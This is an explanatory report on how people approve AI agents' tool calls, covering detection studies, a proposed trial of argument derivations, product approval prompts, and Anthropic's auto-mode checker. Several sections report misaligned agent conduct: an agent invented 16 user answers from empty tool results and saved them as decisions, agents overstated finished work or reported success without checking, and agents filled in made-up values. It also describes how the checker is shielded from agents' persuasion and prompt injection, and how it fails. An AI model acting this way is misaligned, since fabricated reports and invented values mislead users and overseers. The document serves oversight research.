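The detection rates may not hold when people approve pending calls. Two-thirds of the answers in the second study were wrong, and participants knew their job was to judge them. An approver who sees one wrong call in 20 has less reason to stay alert, and Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to warnings as they repeat. In their own survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. These self-reports suggest that developers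 who review finished code carefully don't always take the same care with approvals.

People approving a call might catch fewer or more errors than participants in these studies did. Some participants in the first study opened the trace because the finished answer looked implausible, but a pending call has no result yet. However, a call such as book_car has only six values to check, far fewer than the steps in a long web search. The approver may also be the user, who knows without reading the trace that they never asked for full insurance.

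### The missing trial

None of these studies showed people a derivation for each argument of a pending call and measured which wrong values they stopped. The closest is the study by He and colleagues, in which an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo handled simulated tasks such as credit card payments and flight bookings. In some versions, participants saw each proposed action with its arguments before it ran, and could let it proceed, give feedback or fill in the values themselves. The paper describes no derivations for those values, so the study can't show whether derivations help.

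A trial could add them by showing the same pending calls with no derivation, with a faithful one, and with a plausible but false one. Suppose that the agent writes "full" for every rental and that it chose K-204 because of the "our pick" label, though K-204 is also the cheapest automatic. Participants would first read a description of the trip saying that the user's employer already provides insurance, which makes "full" wrong, though K-204 is still right.

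| Version | insurance = "full" (wrong) | vehicle_id = "K-204" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| No derivation | Value only | Value only |
| Faithful | The user named no level of cover; the agent writes "full" for every rental. | The search result labels K-204 "our pick". |
| Plausible but false | The user wants a worry-free trip. | The agent compared the rates and took the cheapest automatic. |

The faithful line should help people reject the insurance, but it may also make them reject the correct car, because a promotional label is a poor reason to choose it. The trial would therefore have to measure how often people refuse wrong calls and correct ones, how long they take, and which argument they object to.

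To write the faithful lines, the researchers need to know what determined each value, which requires repeated runs like those with the edited car search. They should also keep all derivations similar in length and tone, so that participants can't spot the false ones by style. The description of the trip should contain facts missing from the conversation, because real approvers often know things the agent doesn't.

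*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) offers a way to run such a trial inside a working agent. The study's software froze every agent turn that contained tool calls and sent a random half for review before anything ran. The reviewer, a language model, could approve the calls or replace them. A trial with people could freeze calls in the same way and randomly choose which version of the derivation to show.

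The study would need many more than 12 participants. If each person reviews 60 calls and 5% are wrong, each person sees three wrong calls, one in each version. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference between detection rates of 55% and 65%, the study would need about 376 wrong calls per version, and so about 376 people. The 60 calls must all be different, so that nobody sees the same call twice, and the version in which each call appears must vary between participants.

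The results would still need to be combined with an estimate of how often agents write false derivations for wrong values. If *q* is that share, the overall detection rate with derivations is:

*d* = (1 − *q*) · *d*_faithful + *q* · *d*_false

Suppose people catch 50% of wrong calls when they see no derivation, 70% when they see a faithful one, and 30% when they see a plausible but false one. Showing derivations then helps only if fewer than half of the derivations for wrong values are false. If agents usually write a plausible reason for a value they invented, people would approve more wrong calls with derivations than if they saw only the call.

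## Approval and reasoning records in deployed agents

People already approve agents' tool calls every day, although nobody has run such a trial. Products differ in what they show users, and few developers have published data on how users respond. Most of the figures come from Anthropic and concern its coding agent, Claude Code, whose tool calls are mostly computer commands.

### What an approval prompt shows

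The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its November 2025 specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications show the tool's inputs before sending them. The stated purpose of showing the inputs is to prevent data leaks, not to let people check where a value came from. The protocol has no standard field for recording the reason for a tool call.

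Products differ in what they show users before a tool call runs. In Microsoft's code editor VS Code, as documented in 2025, the user can expand a confirmation dialog to read and edit the arguments before allowing the call. Claude Code shows the command with a short model-written description. Versions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex from late 2025 could also show a one-sentence reason when the model asked to run a command outside its restricted environment.

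None of these prompts gives a source for each argument. In the car rental, an approver shown all the arguments would see insurance="full" with no source and would have to notice it without help. A description such as "Book the cheapest automatic from 13 to 16 March" is quicker to read but doesn't mention insurance.

### Reasoning that the provider withholds

An approver with doubts might want to read the model's full reasoning, but OpenAI returns a summary instead. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for its Claude 4 models and Google's for Gemini described the same practice. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Qwen3 can store everything it writes, including its reasoning.

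In its o4-mini walkthrough, OpenAI shows what a developer receives when the model looks up an ID for London. The record contains a reasoning item with an identifier and an empty summary, followed by the call with city="London". An auditor can tell that the model reasoned before the call but can't see what it wrote. Developers who manage the conversation themselves have to keep the reasoning items and send them back to avoid an error, even though they can't read the reasoning.

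A summary can also contain wording that wasn't in the hidden reasoning. For one question about temperatures, the walkthrough prints a 76-word summary, but the usage record lists only 64 tokens of hidden reasoning. Since a word takes at least one token, the summary is longer than the reasoning, so some of its wording must be new. An auditor who finds a revealing phrase in a summary therefore can't be sure that the model wrote it before the call.

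Summaries also don't give a reason for each argument in a call. The only summary in the walkthrough's run of 18 calls gives a reason for searching for news about Sochi, but not for including "2025" in the query. The auditor can trace that year to the user's question, but without help from the summary.

### Reasoning fields in developer libraries

Developers can get around hidden reasoning by having the model write an explanation inside the call. Tzolov (2025), in *Explainable AI Agents*, describes how to do this with Spring AI, a library for building AI applications in Java. The developer defines extra fields, such as "innerThought" for the model's reasoning and "confidence" for how sure it is, and decides which are required. Spring AI adds these fields to the tool's schema before the model sees it. When the model calls the tool, the library passes the extra fields to the developer's own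 code, which can log them or store them as memories for later conversations. The library can then remove them before the tool runs.

The Python library ToolRegistry has a similar feature. According to ToolRegistry's *Rationale-Augmented Tool Calling*, the library adds a text field, "toolcall_reason", and always strips it before the function runs. The model may leave it empty. The feature is off by default in the core library but on in the server version.

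In both libraries' published examples, the explanation comes after the real argument. ToolRegistry's example gives the city as "Tokyo" and then the reason, "I should call get_weather with city=Tokyo." If the model wrote the fields in that order, the reason came too late to influence the choice of city, even though both libraries capture it before the tool runs. A developer can put the explanation field first in the schema, but should check that the model also fills it in first.

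Both libraries also have the model explain why it chose the tool, but not where each value came from. For the booking, a model could give a full answer by writing that the user wants to rent a car, without mentioning insurance. Spring AI lets developers change what the model is asked to explain, so they could add a field for the source of each argument.

ConnectOnion, which makes software for building agents, tried a "reason" field and dropped it. Its *An Action Is Not a Reason* describes an agent that ran a command to identify the operating system. In the "reason" field, the model wrote that it needed to inspect the system because the user had asked it to verify release readiness. ConnectOnion objected that this repeated the request and presented a generated account of motivation as fact. It renamed the field "summary" and asked for a short action phrase, which produced "Check the operating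 system". Users can see the command and its raw output with one click.

| | Spring AI | ToolRegistry | ConnectOnion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | Whatever the developer asks for, such as step-by-step reasoning | Why it chose the tool and what it expects | A short phrase for the action |
| Is it required? | The developer decides | No | No; a label based on the tool's name replaces a missing one |
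| Position in the published example | After the argument | After the argument | Not shown |
| Does the tool receive it? | Only if the developer leaves it in | No | No, unless the tool has its own "summary" argument |

An action phrase is easier to check than a motive, because a reader can compare it with the command. But ConnectOnion designed its display for people following a run, and someone approving a call needs more detail. "Book a rental car" would accurately summarize the booking whatever level of insurance it included. The arguments would have to be visible from the start, since an approver who suspects nothing has no reason to click to see them.

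### How often people approve

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules cover programs such as Python that can execute any code, so they allow nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

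Experienced users are less likely to approve calls one at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that they still oversee the agent but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

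That is plausible, but the interruption rate is limited evidence for it. Someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt, so the rate would rise with auto-approval even if people watched no more closely. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

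On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified each call in isolation, and Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review the work later.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

A high approval rate is what we'd expect from careful people if nearly all the calls are fine. Suppose 3% of calls are wrong. An approver who refuses exactly those calls approves 97%. So does one who refuses 3% of calls at random, but that person lets 97% of the wrong calls through. With *w*, *d* and *f* again standing for the shares of calls that are wrong, of wrong calls caught and of correct calls refused:

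refusal rate = *w* · *d* + (1 − *w*) · *f*

The refusal rate does set an upper limit on detection, because *d* can't exceed the refusal rate divided by *w*. If 5% of calls were wrong, people who refuse 3% could catch at most 60% of them. But Anthropic doesn't report how many of the prompted calls were wrong, so we can't work out the limit for Claude Code.

The rise from 93% to 97% is equally ambiguous. People may have become less careful, the models may have improved, or the mix of users and commands may have changed.

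Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms users can compare with what they want, and rejecting it early saves work. The difference in rates doesn't show that users review plans more carefully than permission requests, because they can reject a sound plan out of preference, and correcting a plan at the start should lead to fewer bad commands later.

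An Anthropic experiment provides better evidence of inattention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, or 13.6% (95% interval about 12–16%), well below the detection rates in the laboratory studies of finished answers. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits habituation, though testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

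The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose files are at risk. They also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it argues in the post for replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The experiment tested dangerous commands, not wrong values in harmless-looking calls, and didn't compare prompts with and without a derivation. Still, people who overlook an obviously destructive command seem unlikely to notice an unwanted insurance option at the same point in a session.

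### A checker that never reads the reasoning

The automatic check, called auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. A language model reviews the riskier calls in place of the user. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so adding their decisions would have raised detection by less than one percentage point.

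This checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's explanations nor the tools' results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved an action. Hiding the tools' results protects the checker from prompt injection. In Anthropic's tests on actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the checker did worse when it could read both the explanations and the results. Because the two were added together, the tests don't show how much harm the explanations did alone. The result is consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that judges often accepted wrong values when the accompanying text agreed with them.

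Anthropic accepts that this design limits how well the checker can verify arguments. If the agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the checker can't determine whether the ID came from a search or was invented. K-204 would pose the same problem, because the checker wouldn't receive the list of cars. The checker can detect that the user never mentioned insurance, but its rules mainly concern destructive or unauthorised actions, so a booking with the wrong cover might pass.

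Auto mode can catch some guessed values. In one incident, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this because the user may have meant another job.

The checker also misjudges whether the user has authorised an action. An early version let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but mistook something the user had written for permission. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

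### Logs in which the reasoning and the action differ

Logs can show how often an agent's written reasoning departs from its sources or its actions. The closest real case to the insurance line comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which examined 8,600 coding sessions for agents overstating what they had done. One agent was supposed to interview its user and record the answers. The question tool was broken, and all 16 calls returned an empty answer. After each one, the agent's reasoning named a choice that the user had supposedly made, such as "Auto-merge when possible". The agent then saved these invented choices as the user's decisions, in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user noticed only when they saw the summary, and asked where the answers had come from.

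Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen a specific source cited for every decision. The tool results next to it were empty, so a program that checked whether each quoted answer existed would have caught all 16.

Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of sessions. A model judged the sessions, and a second model challenged each severe case. The rate can't be used to estimate how often derivations are false, because it excludes milder cases and covers many kinds of false claims, most of them about finished work rather than where a value came from.

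Rates were much higher in a benchmark of scientific tasks. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models more than 25,000 times on problems such as identifying a molecule from its spectra. They annotated a sample of runs in which the agent wrote its reasoning between tool calls.

| Pattern in the annotated runs | Share of runs |
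|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and designed no test for it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief because evidence contradicted it | 26% |

In one run, the agent retrieved 20 candidate structures, including the right one, but guessed without consulting the list. In another, it noted that its proposed molecule didn't match the measured spectrum and submitted it anyway. The first case matters more for provenance records because the log contains the correct source shortly before the answer, and an auditor could easily assume the agent had used it.

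These percentages are the share of runs with at least one such lapse, not the share of steps or values affected. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, also annotated the runs, but its labels matched human labels 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25 runs. Ignoring evidence was most common in routine workflows (82% of runs), where some results may not have needed a response.

A derivation can also be true without giving a reason for the action. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what* includes the log of an agent based on Llama-3.3-70B that had to log in to a website. After submitting the password, the agent clicked on another element and gave the reason "Logout link is present, indicating a successful login." The link did indicate success, but that was a reason to stop rather than click again.

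Sometimes a model's judgement about whether it needs a tool doesn't match what it does next. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared how often models judged correctly but acted wrongly with how often they judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that always required a tool, the first outcome was more common by 42.58 percentage points for a version of Qwen3-235B without a thinking stage, and by only 1.96 points for the version with one. Reasoning evidently helped that model act on its judgement, but the comparison covers whether the model called a tool, not which values it put in the call.

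*When Agents Look the Same* (2026) has a more useful category for values, which covers calls to the right tool with different values from those the model had stated. A program could often detect such a mismatch before the call runs, but the insurance line would pass this test because the derivation and the call both use "full". *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) calls the underlying behavior over-helpfulness, where models replace something missing with a plausible alternative, and lists it as one of four recurring failures in 900 benchmark runs.

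To find invented values, a checker has to compare the call with the conversation. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, make this comparison with AgentPex, a tool that uses language models to review logs. They applied it to 424 customer service benchmark runs. In one run, an agent cancelled two duplicate flights and got a perfect score for the outcome. AgentPex found no invented arguments, but found that the agent had reported success without looking up the reservations again. A company that audits only outcomes would miss this. If a cancellation failed without an error message, an agent that skipped this check could wrongly tell the customer it had succeeded.

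### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. A car-rental agent would not normally count as high-risk. Providers must design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article doesn't require an explanation of each action or a derivation of each argument. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as machinery.
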